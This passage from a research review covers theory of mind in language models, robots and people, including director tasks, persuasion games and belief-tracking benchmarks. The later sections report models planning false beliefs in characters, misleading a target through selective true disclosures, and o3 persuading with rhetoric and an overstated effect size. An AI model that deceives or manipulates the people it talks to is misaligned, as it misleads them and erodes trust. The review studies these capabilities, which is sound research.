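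The title's comparison with chimpanzees is even weaker, because Yang and colleagues did not test any. They write that apes cannot track what other apes know, and cite a 2008 review by Call and Tomasello. But Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees do understand what others see and know, though not that others can have false beliefs. The characters in Yang and colleagues' next-action stories mostly lack knowledge rather than hold false beliefs, so the stories draw on the ability that Call and Tomasello credited to chimpanzees.

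Results are hard to find for the newer models released since these studies. GPT-5.4 scored 77 per cent on what appears to be SimpleToM in Yang and colleagues' comparison of tests, against GPT-5's average of 68 per cent over the three questions. This suggests some progress, if both figures cover the same questions. Saxena and colleagues' study is from October 2026 but used only three small open models.

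### Hiding what a character missed, or stating it

Some researchers build the missing step into the prompt. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, introduced a method called SimToM, which works in two stages:

1. The model reads the story and lists only the events that a named character knows about.
2. In a separate prompt, the model receives that list in place of the story and answers the question.

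For the story about Mark, the list would include the stick and the missing dog but not the injured stranger. Even a model that assumes everyone knows what it has just read would answer correctly, because the second prompt contains only the belief attributed to Mark (bᵢⱼ in the formal statement). The model no longer has to keep that belief separate from its own.

Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on ToMi, a set of Sally and Anne stories that a program generates from templates. GPT-4's accuracy on the false-belief questions rose from 25.5 to 87.8 per cent. When the researchers put both stages into one prompt for GPT-3.5, the method worked much less well, probably because the prompt still contained the events the model was supposed to ignore. When people filtered the stories for the models, the models came close to solving the tests. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore working out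 what the character knew.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, argue that filtering creates its own problems. The model has to produce the filtered story in a strict format, and it sometimes removes an event that the character witnessed. Their method, also called PICTURE, leaves the story intact. The model explains in its own words what the character knows and does not know, then reasons step by step to an answer. For the dog story, the model might write that Mark does not know Rufus has found an injured person.

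Jeon and Lee first tested the idea by adding "[character's name] does not know that" before each event the character had missed. Models did much better on false-belief questions and no worse on true-belief ones. In PICTURE, the model writes such statements itself. The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly with four kinds of prompt. BigToM's stories are more natural than ToMi's, and FANToM uses group conversations that some people leave and rejoin.

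| Prompt | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 41.1 | 64.6 | 10.8 |
| "Think step by step" | 56.1 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| SimToM | 70.4 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| PICTURE | 86.0 | 83.5 | 58.1 |

Across models and tests, PICTURE did 7.3 per cent better on false-belief questions than existing prompting methods. The gain does not seem to come from models assuming that characters are always ignorant. Half of the BigToM questions involve true beliefs, and GPT-3.5's overall scores imply that it got about 91 per cent of those right with PICTURE and 93 per cent with SimToM. GPT-4o, the newest model in the study, got 88.6 per cent of BigToM's false-belief questions right without help and 96.5 per cent with PICTURE.

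Stating what a character doesn't know also helps when a model has to act as well as predict. To warn Mary, an assistant needs to know that the crisps are mouldy and that she doesn't know it. SimToM's filtered story omits both facts, while PICTURE keeps them. But both methods depend on someone first identifying Mary as the person whose knowledge matters, so neither can show whether the model would have considered her knowledge unprompted.

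## Following instructions from someone who sees less

We can use Mary's ignorance of the mould to predict that she will pay for the crisps. A listener sometimes has to use a speaker's ignorance to work out what the speaker is asking for, because the speaker's words may fit an object that only the listener can see. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) studied this problem in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, using an experiment that psychologists now call the director task.

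### The small candle

Two people sit on either side of an upright grid of 16 slots. One, the director, works for the experimenters and tells the other, the participant, which objects to move. Some slots are closed on the director's side. In one grid, the participant can see three candles, but the director can see only the larger two. The director asks the participant to move "the small candle".

The director can only mean a candle he knows about. Let P be the set of objects the participant can see and D the set the director can see. The right candle is the smallest one in P ∩ D, the set of objects both can see. Suppose the candles are 3, 5 and 8 centimetres tall, and the participant can see all three but the director can see only the taller two. "The small candle" is then the 5-centimetre one. A participant who searches P alone will pick up the 3-centimetre candle, which is an egocentric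 error.

Keysar and colleagues gave 20 adults six grids like this one and six control grids, in which an irrelevant object, such as a toy monkey, replaced the hidden candle. The participants reached for the hidden object on 23 per cent of the test trials and never in the controls. They stopped themselves in about a quarter of those reaches, and in the rest they picked the object up and moved it. An eye tracker showed that they also settled on the right object about 1.4 seconds later, on average, than in the controls.

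Some participants may not have noticed which slots were closed. In a second experiment, 40 adults put the objects in the closed slots themselves, but still reached for those objects on 20 per cent of trials. Just before the instruction, they looked mainly at the objects that both people could see, but after hearing it they also searched the closed slots. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people sometimes interpret words from their own point of view and then use what they know about the speaker to correct themselves.

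A later version by Keysar's group, in 2003, produced more errors. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, report that its participants tried to move the hidden object in 30 per cent of cases, and that 71 per cent of them did so at least once in four cases. But the director read from a script whose words often fit the hidden object better than the one he meant. For example, he said "the tape" when he meant a cassette, while a roll of sticky tape sat in a closed slot.

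Hawkins and Goodman repeated the experiment online. Participants made the error in 43 per cent of cases when directors used the scripted wording, and in 24 per cent when directors chose their own words, which tended to be more precise. Most of the remaining errors involved two pairs of objects, hairbrushes and erasers, that are hard to tell apart in words. Without those pairs, the error rate was 10 per cent.

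Hawkins and Goodman argue that the original errors came from good social reasoning, because listeners expect a speaker to choose his words carefully when he knows that some objects are hidden from him. This may explain why people don't stop to check what the director can see. Choosing the hidden tape still isn't sensible, because the director can't ask for something he doesn't know about.

A participant could also get every trial right without thinking about the director, by following the rule "ignore the closed slots", so success on the task is weak evidence of perspective taking. Errors are more informative. Earlier studies found that adults make fewer of them when given a rule like this than when following a director, so considering the director's view evidently takes extra effort.

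### Language-model agents in a household

In *Who Sees What?*, Annese, Patania and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text-based game for two language-model agents. The Director knows which object it wants and asks the Matcher to fetch it. Each agent can see only its own location and those next to it. The Matcher can move, open containers, take an object or ask the Director a question, and it writes out its reasoning before each action. Both agents ran on o3-mini, a small reasoning model that is old by late-2026 standards.

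In most of the seven kinds of task, two objects fit the request, such as a red tie and a blue one. Annese and colleagues ran each task five times with no worked examples and five times with each of six sets of examples, for a total of 35 trials per task. The table combines these trials and shows how many times the Matcher took the right object first.

| Task | What the agents can see | Matching object closest to the Matcher | Right first time, out of 35 |
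|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Both see both objects, and the Director names the target exactly | neither is close | 35 |
| Perspective Taking | The Matcher sees both, the Director only the target | both are close | 35 |
| Near | Both see both | the target | 35 |
| Far | Both see both | the wrong one | 1 |
| Hidden | Only the Director sees the target, and nothing else matches | none | 35 |
| Distractor | The Matcher sees only the wrong object, the Director only the target | the wrong one | 11 |
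| Not That | The Matcher sees only the wrong object, the Director both | the wrong one | 1 |

The candle problem is called Perspective Taking, and the Matcher always solved it in one step. Annese and colleagues interpret this as flawless level 1 perspective taking, in which the agent filters out whatever the Director can't see.

Distractor is harder because the Matcher has to reason about a space it can't see. Suppose the Director asks for a tie while the Matcher is standing next to a red one that the Director can't see. There must be another tie that the Director can see. The Matcher should ignore the red tie and look for the other one, but it did so in fewer than a third of trials.

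In Far, both agents see both objects, so the Matcher doesn't need to reason about hidden spaces. The request fits either object, so the Matcher should ask which one the Director wants before taking anything. Asking takes a step, which the Matcher has to judge worthwhile. On average it asked between 1.4 and 2 questions per trial, but it still took the wrong object first in 34 of 35 trials, so its questions came too late or didn't resolve the ambiguity.

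Annese and colleagues describe the agent as falling back on grabbing the closest match and asking if unsure. This habit explains most of the table. It works in Near, where the closest match is the target, and in Hidden, where no wrong object is available, but it leads to the wrong object in Far, Distractor and Not That. Annese and colleagues list Hidden among the tasks on which accuracy dropped, but their results show no errors there.

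Only Perspective Taking needs a further explanation, since both objects are close. The Matcher could have succeeded by considering only the objects the Director can see. But an agent in this game sees only what is near it, so the Matcher could also have succeeded by preferring the object closer to the Director. A tester could distinguish these explanations by putting the wrong object right beside the Director but inside a closed drawer.

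The worked examples came from a planning program that searches for the shortest solution, and o3-mini added written reasoning to each step. The examples made little difference. The best set reduced the average number of steps from 3.11 to 2.97 and questions from 0.91 to 0.83, while the planner averaged 2.14 steps and 0.43 questions. Annese and colleagues suggest that the agent asks questions as if they had almost no downside. This fits Distractor, where the agent averaged at least two questions and the planner asked none, but not Near, where the planner asked one and the agent none. The agent seems to have been poor at judging when a question was useful, not simply too willing to ask.

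### When asking about the view changes the action

Vision-language models take in pictures as well as text, so researchers can show them a scene instead of describing it. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on pictures of a table with coloured blocks, a director on the far side and a screen that hid one block from the director. In one scene, the hidden block was the largest, and the director asked the model to move "the largest block".

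When Zhang and colleagues asked nine models which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71.3 per cent of the time. Asked separately which block to move, the models were right 12 per cent of the time and chose the block hidden from the director 77.8 per cent of the time. On this second question, Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 scenes right, Claude Opus 4.7 got one, and the other seven models got none. In a similar test with people, six-year-olds reached for the hidden object on 52 per cent of trials and adults on 24 per cent.

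This looks like the gap between knowing what someone is unaware of and using that knowledge, which Gu and colleagues found with the mouldy crisps. A reminder helped here too. When Zhang and colleagues put both questions in one prompt, so that the model first stated what the director could see, accuracy on the move rose from 12 per cent to 59.3 per cent. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0 out of 12 to 10 out of 12.

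Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the same researchers, later found the opposite in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*. They used 160 scenes in which the hidden block was always the largest, and asked each model about each scene five times. Without the question about the director's view, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7 per cent of replies. With the question, all six chose it 12 to 88 percentage points more often, although they mostly stated correctly what the director could see. GPT-5.5 was one of the six, so the same question improved its choices in the earlier study but worsened them in this one. The studies used different prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' main results came from models answering without step-by-step reasoning, but nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

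Guo and colleagues think that the question changes how a model reads the request. After stating what the director can see, the model takes "which number will you move?" to be about its own view. Three further results support them:

- Asking how many blocks were on the table, in place of what the director could see, had little effect on the GPT models, so the cause isn't just having to answer something first.
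- When the final question was which block the director *meant*, asking about the director's view raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points in three models. In the same models it raised them by 49 to 88 points when the final question was which block the model would move.
- Qwen3.8-27B, whose written reasoning was available, chose the largest block in its own view in 39 per cent of its reasoning with the question and 12 per cent without it. It described the director's view and then set it aside.

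The request is ambiguous, because people can ask for things they can't see at the moment, such as a book they left in the next room. Keysar and colleagues made clear to participants that only objects visible to both people were part of the game, but the basic prompt here included no such rule. When Guo and colleagues added that the director did not know about the hidden block and was referring only to blocks in view, fewer than 1 per cent of replies reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block.

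That sentence also gives the models the link between what the director sees and what the director means, so the result doesn't show that they can make the link unaided. It does show that many of their apparent egocentric errors depended on how they understood the question. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even with the question that misled the others.

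### How the scene looks from the other side

So far, a listener has needed only level 1 perspective taking, which can be done by checking whether anything blocks the person's line of sight to the object. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes such judgements in people as quick. Level 2 judgements, about how the object looks from the person's position, take more effort because people have to set aside their own view and mentally rotate the scene.

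Directions show the same contrast. Let u be a step in the direction a person is facing and d the step from the person to an object, each written as a pair of numbers (east, north). The object is in front of the person if

u · d > 0

which is the comparison that was enough in the food contest. It is on the person's left if

u₁d₂ − u₂d₁ > 0

Suppose a model looks north across a table at a director who faces south, so u = (0, −1). A cup stands one step east and two steps south of the director, so d = (1, −2). The first product is 2, which puts the cup in front of the director. The second is 0 × (−2) − (−1) × 1 = 1, which puts it on the director's left. The cup is on the right of the picture, so a model that reads left and right straight from the picture will wrongly place it on the director's right.

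Guo and colleagues cite work showing that vision-language models mostly adopt the camera's viewpoint when a prompt doesn't specify one. This isn't necessarily an error, because "on the left" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies whose left. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by naming the viewer. The picture shows a card with a toy monkey on the far side, and the model must say what the monkey sees on the card. To answer, the model has to rotate the card's contents by 180 degrees, which would turn a 6 into a 9.

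Of the models tested, 91.3 per cent scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In 75.88 per cent of the errors, the model gave the answer that matched the camera's view. Most models could also do the separate parts of the task but failed to combine them, scoring lower than their results on those parts would predict.

### People and the two lines

In the usual account of level 2 perspective taking, an observer simulates another person's view by forming something like a picture of it. *Visual perspective-taking and image-like representations* (Samuel, Hagspiel and colleagues, 2021) reports 11 online experiments, with roughly 60 people per group, that tested whether adults do this. Participants saw a photograph of someone looking at two lines of equal length on a wall. The person stood closer to one line, and participants used sliders to show how long each line looked to that person.

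The closer line should look longer. Suppose each line is half a metre long, with half a metre between them, and a woman stands one metre from the wall, opposite the middle of the closer line. That line takes up 2 × arctan(0.25), or about 28 degrees, of her field of view. The other takes up arctan(1.25) − arctan(0.75), or about 14 degrees, so it looks about half as long. Unlike a 6 that becomes a 9, the lines don't turn into something with a different name, so knowing facts about familiar shapes doesn't help.

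In the first experiment, 47 per cent of participants judged that the closer line looked longer and 47 per cent that the farther one did. The split stayed close to even when participants imagined standing in the person's place, and when the photograph remained on the screen while they answered. In one experiment, Samuel and colleagues showed half the participants the view from the woman's position and asked the other half to work it out. Among those who saw the view, 86 per cent judged the closer line longer, compared with 40 per cent of those who had to work it out. Another 40 per cent of the second group chose the farther line.

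Some participants might have answered based on the woman's knowledge that the lines were equal. Samuel and colleagues therefore asked others what a photograph taken from her position would show, which doesn't depend on what she knew. Those participants did hardly any better.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that most people answer from personal and often mistaken rules about how vision works. For instance, someone might believe that the eye makes up for distance by stretching whatever is farther away. If people had simulated the view badly, they should have disagreed about *how much* longer the closer line looked, but they should not have chosen the farther line nearly as often. Samuel and colleagues accept that a minority may have simulated the view. The test is also unusual, and people might picture familiar things more readily than plain lines.

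This weakens the case for requiring a machine to simulate another agent's view before it counts as taking that agent's perspective, since most adults would apparently fail the same test. It also means that failing to reconstruct the dominant's view does not by itself show that the agent in the food contest failed at perspective taking. A rule that a 6 looks like a 9 to a viewer standing opposite can be part of perspective taking, provided the model keeps that answer separate from what it sees itself and applies the rule only when it fits the viewer's position.

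A machine shouldn't copy people's mistakes in perspective taking. A robot that passes someone a tool or lines up a part needs to judge correctly what the person can see, and simulating their view is one way to get this right.

### A robot that imagines what its partner sees

Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, built such a simulation into a robot's software. In one of their tasks, a robot holds a table that needs a peg fitted into a hole. The table blocks the robot's view of both, but a person standing opposite can see them. The robot works out what the person sees and believes in three steps:

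1. It generates several complete scenes that would fit what its own camera shows.
2. For each scene, it predicts what the person would see from where he is standing.
3. It runs each predicted view through a copy of its own model of the world, to get what the person would believe after seeing it.

The robot doesn't know where the hole is, but it can represent that the person does. Like the man whose sister hid the present, it has to consider several possibilities for what the other person knows, and it gets these from the generated scenes.

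To produce varied scenes, Chen and colleagues split the robot's internal state at each moment into two parts, zₜ = [sₜ, hₜ], where sₜ covers what its sensors detect and hₜ covers what they don't. During training, the robot also receives a full view of the scene, and it learns to make its estimate of hₜ from its own limited view match the estimate it would make from the full view. An earlier design with an undivided state tended to produce a blurry average of the possible scenes.

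The difference matters most when the robot has little information. In a second task, a person looks at one of six objects on a screen that the robot can't see, and describes it to the robot one detail at a time. Before the first message, the robot should give each object a probability of 1/6. After "brown", it should give a brown table and a brown cabinet 1/2 each, and "table" then rules out the cabinet. Chen and colleagues scored the robot's estimates by KL divergence, where zero is perfect. A robot that always put all the probability on one object would score ln 6 = 1.79 at the start, ln 2 = 0.69 after "brown", and zero at the end if it had the right object. The simpler designs showed this weakness, doing well once the robot had all the information but worse before that. LEAPT was better early on but stayed slightly too uncertain at the end.

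In the third task, a false-belief test, a simulated person saw which of two boxes held a drill and left. The robot then either switched the boxes or didn't. When it switched them, only LEAPT captured the person's false belief about where the drill was.

Chen and colleagues also tried the first two tasks with 12 people in virtual reality. In the table task, the robot asked how far the hole was from the peg and moved the table until the person confirmed that the two were lined up. The best version of LEAPT estimated people's beliefs more accurately than both simpler designs in both tasks (P < 0.001 for each comparison). Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the better estimates helped the robot finish sooner or make fewer mistakes.

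They also didn't ask participants what they believed. When someone said the object was a table, the standard for comparison was an even spread over all the tables, even though that person could see exactly which one it was. The study therefore measured how well the robot handled its own uncertainty about what its partner knew. The software also told the robot exactly where the person was, which it might not know in a workshop.

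## Choosing what to tell another agent

To choose what to tell someone, you need to estimate what they know and also work out which missing facts would affect what they are doing. Suppose a friend is about to drive to the airport along a road that has just closed. You can predict her route just by realising that she hasn't heard about the closure, but to help her you have to check whether she has heard, work out which of the things you know would change her route, and tell her that one. She may also not know that a café in the terminal has shut, but telling her wouldn't affect her drive.

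In the notation of the formal statement, agent i wants agent j to choose some action a*. It needs a message m for which

argmaxₐ Uⱼ(a | bᵢⱼ + m) = a*

Uⱼ is the value j would put on each action, and bᵢⱼ + m is what i expects j to believe after hearing the message. If i is wrong about j's knowledge or preferences, it may choose a message that has no effect or the opposite effect. This is functional theory of mind in the sense of Riemer and colleagues, because i has to act on its prediction, as the tailor and the surgeon did without being able to talk.

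### Two facts out of nine

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, such as public trust in AI, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows only five. The persuader can send eight messages and may not give false information.

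The target is a program that chooses whichever proposal best fits its preferences, given the facts it has. If two proposals tie for first, it keeps the one it preferred earlier. It answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or likes, but doesn't volunteer any information.

The following round fills in the details of an example from the paper. The persuader wants proposal A. The target likes public trust, dislikes fast AI development and doesn't care about safety. It scores each proposal by adding a point for every effect it likes and subtracting one for every effect it dislikes. At the start, the target knows that proposal C raises trust and that A doesn't affect trust.

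| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| C speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B slows development | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| B raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader should stop after the second fact. Praising A is not enough, because that only brings A level with C. Telling the target everything also fails, because the target would then choose B, which suits it best. Moore and colleagues designed every round so that neither approach would work. If the target had liked fast development, the same two facts would have made it prefer C even more strongly. The persuader therefore needs to know the target's preferences before it says anything.

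In one condition, the persuader's screen showed what the target knew and liked. In the other, the persuader had to ask.

### Telling before asking

The 124 human participants won 29 per cent of games when they had to ask about the target's knowledge and preferences and 22 per cent when they could see them, which is not a significant difference. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78 per cent when it could see this information. When it had to ask, it did not do significantly better than the 10 per cent that Moore and colleagues set as chance level.

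They chose that standard by imagining a persuader that reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some. It wins if it reveals both useful facts and neither of the two that favour the rival proposal:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both useful ones. Their product is highest at n = 6, where it is 7.5 per cent.

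People and o1-preview therefore struggled with different things. People gained nothing from seeing the target's preferences, so their difficulty was probably in working out which facts to reveal. That is hard to do in one's head, with up to seventeen pieces of information to track, and some participants won every game while others won none. The model could work out what to reveal but rarely gathered the information it needed to do so. People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40 per cent of games, while none of the models that Moore and colleagues tested did so in more than 23 per cent. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, against 0.5 for people. In one game printed in the paper, it didn't ask what the target valued until its seventh message, when the target had already come to favour its proposal.

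Moore and colleagues conclude that the models do not model other agents as people do, but their variations on the game suggest a narrower failure, at least for o1-preview. When they gave it a fixed menu of moves that included asking about knowledge and asking about preferences, it won 80 per cent of games, about as many as when it could see the answers. Showing it an example of a well-played game raised its success rate to 60 per cent. Each variation had only 20 games, but the improvements are large. The model evidently could use the target's answers once it had them. Similarly, the models in the mouldy crisps example overlooked Mary's ignorance until a prompt told them to consider what each person was aware of.

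The models without extended reasoning had a different problem. Asking only helps a speaker that can work out what the answer implies, and these models won no more often even when some variations got them to ask about everything in as many as 100% of their games.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later reasoning model. It won 65 per cent of games when it could see the target's preferences and 6 per cent when it had to ask. When it had to ask, o3 differed from people more in how many facts it revealed than in how many questions it asked. It asked 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. A speaker can't take back a fact, so asking about the target's preferences after revealing it may be too late. In one game, o3 opened by praising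 its proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust, and learned only after its fourth message that the target disliked both.

Both models are old by late 2026, and these results may not hold for their successors.

### What assistants find out about their users

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other well enough for their purpose, which linguists call grounding. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines grounding in logs of conversations with AI assistants that ran on OpenAI models, and compares them with conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels.

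| Share of turns | AI assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or gives clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant says more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the models were a third as likely as people to clarify, but the people in that comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6 per cent of turns. The people who played assistants clarified no more often than the models did. The other two rows are better evidence of a problem, although the two kinds of conversation involved different tasks. Users had to correct AI assistants far more often than human ones. A user's turn tried to fix a misunderstanding 12 per cent of the time overall, and 30 per cent of the time if the user's previous turn had done so.

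An assistant that doesn't know what a user needs can compensate by saying more than the user asked for. If it can't tell which of three points the user is missing, it can explain all three. This fails in MindGames because the extra facts change the target's choice. With a real user it usually only adds reading time, so the approach can work, though the one important point may be hard to find.

A clarifying question helps when the user has the missing fact, but assistants increasingly have facts that the user lacks, because they read files and act on the user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a letter ending a contract next month. She believes the notice period is 30 days, but the assistant has read the contract and found that the period is 90 days. The assistant needs to tell her this before it drafts the letter. If it assumes she knows whatever it has read, it will leave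 this out, which is an egocentric error. Shaikh and colleagues counted conversational moves in the logs and did not compare what each side knew, so their results can't be used to measure how often this happens.

Studies of explanation come a little closer, because the model has knowledge that the listener lacks. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour, for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Other people then judged which group each answer suited. They picked the intended group for about half of the answers, compared with a third expected from guessing, and judged most answers to be at high-school level. For passages that the researchers had chosen from the web for each group, the figure was 79 per cent. That comparison covers only 40 questions, and the researchers had searched sources already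 aimed at the right readers, such as research papers for graduates. In a second experiment, readers found GPT-4's answers about 20 per cent less suited to their own needs than the web passages.

The prompt named the audience, so GPT-4 did not have to find out anything about the reader, but it still often failed to choose suitable content. In MindGames, o1-preview did this step well, but choosing what to say in a game with nine facts and a scoring rule is far simpler than deciding what someone with a high-school education already knows about leaves. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar figure for explanations of plans made by a machine. In one of its two case studies, participants identified the intended kind of reader in 49.8 per cent of responses. Explanations for non-experts were among the hardest to recognise.

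An assistant can also estimate what a user knows without asking. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that infers expertise from the wording of each query and from how the user types. An expert who words a question carelessly might look like a beginner from the text alone, and typing behaviour gives the system more evidence. But general expertise is only a rough guide to what a user knows, since even a lawyer won't know a contract's notice period without having read the contract.

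The Minecraft-playing agents in *MindForge* (Lică, Colle and colleagues, 2024) keep a record of what their partner has perceived, believes and wants, and update it as the two talk. An expert agent can use this record to find and correct the mistaken belief behind a beginner's failure. With help from an expert running on GPT-4, agents running on weaker models reached three times as many milestones as those that used an earlier design and worked alone. But the new agents also had better memories and could talk to each other, so the comparison does not show how much the record of the partner contributed.

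Noticing a misunderstanding is harder when the user's question rests on a mistake. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) gives five models questions that have no answer and tests whether they point out the problem, and whether they correct themselves when the user objects. Some of the objections are misleading, so a model that simply gives way to the user will fail. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that an assistant that asks clarifying questions seems to have understood, so users may check its answer less carefully even if it contains errors.

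### Producing a belief by moving a laptop

An agent can change what others believe by telling them something or by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) studies the second method by reversing the false-belief task, in which a model reads a story and says what a character believes. The model instead receives the belief as a goal and has to bring about the events that lead to it.

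In one example, the goal is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room while it is really in reception and she is in the cafeteria. The solution has three steps:

1. Put Olivia in the break room together with the laptop.
2. Send her to the cafeteria.
3. Take the laptop to reception while she is away.

Some goals involve one agent's belief about another's belief. To make Olivia wrongly think that Liam believes the laptop is in the break room, the model could let the two of them see it there together, take Olivia away, and then move Liam and the laptop to reception. If the model moved Liam and the laptop before taking Olivia away, she would see the laptop leave.

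Slater and colleagues made 120 goals, some of which combined two or three simpler ones, and set each in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Of these 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. They also wrote a question version of every task, in which the model read a story where the goal was achieved, then answered questions about what each character believed. The table gives the percentage of false-belief tasks that each model completed by acting, and the percentage for which it answered every question correctly.

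| | Acting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 |
| People | 55 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 10 |

Three of the models could usually say what the characters believed but could not reliably bring those beliefs about. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, although often on different tasks. It completed 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, and correctly answered the questions for 62 tasks it failed to complete. Whether a model answers such questions correctly is therefore a poor guide to what it can do when it acts.

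The comparison with people is less reliable. The 40 participants dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text, and each task had only one human attempt. GPT-5's success rate also varied by about 5 percentage points between settings, compared with about 1 point for people.

A model could complete the simplest false-belief tasks by putting a person and an object in the same room, taking the person away, then moving the object, all without attributing any belief to that person. A fixed recipe like this is less reliable when a task combines goals, because a move that serves one goal can let someone see something that spoils another. Still, real people would be harder to mislead than these characters, who go wherever the model sends them, never talk to one another and assume nothing beyond what they have seen.

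### Informing and misleading

These tasks are also a controlled test of deception, since most of them can be completed only by giving someone a false belief. Deceiving someone takes the same skill as informing them, which is tracking what they have seen. For example, the model has to make sure that Olivia sees the laptop's last move if the goal is for her to know where it is, and that she misses that move if the goal is to deceive her.

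The same is true of MindGames. With full information, the target in the worked round would choose B. A helpful persuader could tell it that B slows development and raises trust, and the target would then choose B. A persuader that wants A also reveals two facts but says nothing about B. Both facts are true, yet the target ends up wrong about which proposal suits it best. In the formula, the two persuaders differ only in a*, the action the speaker is aiming for.

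People and models were both worse at producing false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of its odds on a true-belief task. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for efforts to make AI systems safe, but the reassurance is weak. False beliefs take more planning, and the human participants showed the same gap, so the models may simply have found the tasks harder. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that, because they assigned the goals, the results show what the models can do when instructed and not whether they would choose to deceive anyone.

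### Persuading without a model of the listener

Persuasion is poor evidence of perspective taking unless the task rules out arguments that work on nearly everyone. A campaign leaflet, for example, can change many readers' minds by giving reasons that most people find convincing, and its writer doesn't have to know what any particular reader believes.

The MindGames target ruled them out because only the right facts could persuade it. In their 2026 study, Moore and colleagues also replaced this target with people, who played a role with assigned preferences in one experiment and followed their own preferences in another. The table gives the percentage of games that persuaders won when the target's knowledge and preferences were hidden and when they were visible.

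| Target | People, hidden | People, shown | o3, hidden | o3, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 22 | 6 | 65 |
| People with assigned preferences | 34 | 35 | 51 | 66 |
| People with their own preferences | 37 | 54 | 43 | 94 |

With hidden preferences, o3 won 6 per cent of games against the program and 51 per cent against people in the role-playing experiment, where it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues then checked what the program would have chosen after hearing the same facts, and found that it would have picked o3's proposal in only 2 per cent of those games. The figure for human persuaders was also 2 per cent, so they too were winning without finding the two decisive facts.

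This is partly because people are more accommodating than the program. If two proposals seem equally good, the program keeps its first choice, but a person may go along with the persuader. People also volunteer what they want, so the persuader doesn't have to ask. Neither tendency necessarily means that o3 talked anyone into a bad choice. Judged by their assigned preferences, the human targets almost never chose worse than the program would have.

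Some of o3's success probably came from rhetoric. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, seemingly to change what the listener valued rather than what they knew. In a game against the program, it claimed that its proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects, although the game specifies only whether something goes up or down.

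Despite these results, o3 could have built a model of its listeners from what they volunteered. It succeeded in 94 per cent of games when it could see people's own preferences, which suggests that it used them, although there were only 18 such games. Moore and colleagues also accept that o3 may have failed against the program because it planned poorly or because the program was so uncooperative. A more direct test would be to show o3 another person's preferences in place of the listener's. The swap should reduce its success if it tailors its arguments to the preferences it sees, but should make little difference if it relies on arguments that suit almost anyone.

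## What goes on inside a language model that tracks beliefs

Showing o3 another person's preferences would test whether its arguments depend on its listener. Researchers can make a similar swap inside a model by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a different story. This helps when answers alone can't show whether the model tracks what John saw or follows a long rule about absences and containers.

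Keller and Eisenmann describe the problem using David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Story tests mostly concern the task. Engineers know exactly how the physical parts of a language model work, but they did not write its procedure, which came from training.

### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

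A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers update these lists in turn, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. To find out whether the lists contain some fact, a researcher can train a probe on them. A typical probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the recorded activity, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

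A successful probe shows only that the model's activity carries the information, not that the model uses it. Similarly, the temperature of a car's exhaust shows how hard the engine is working, but cooling the exhaust would not slow the car. The probe of the food-contest agent had this limitation.

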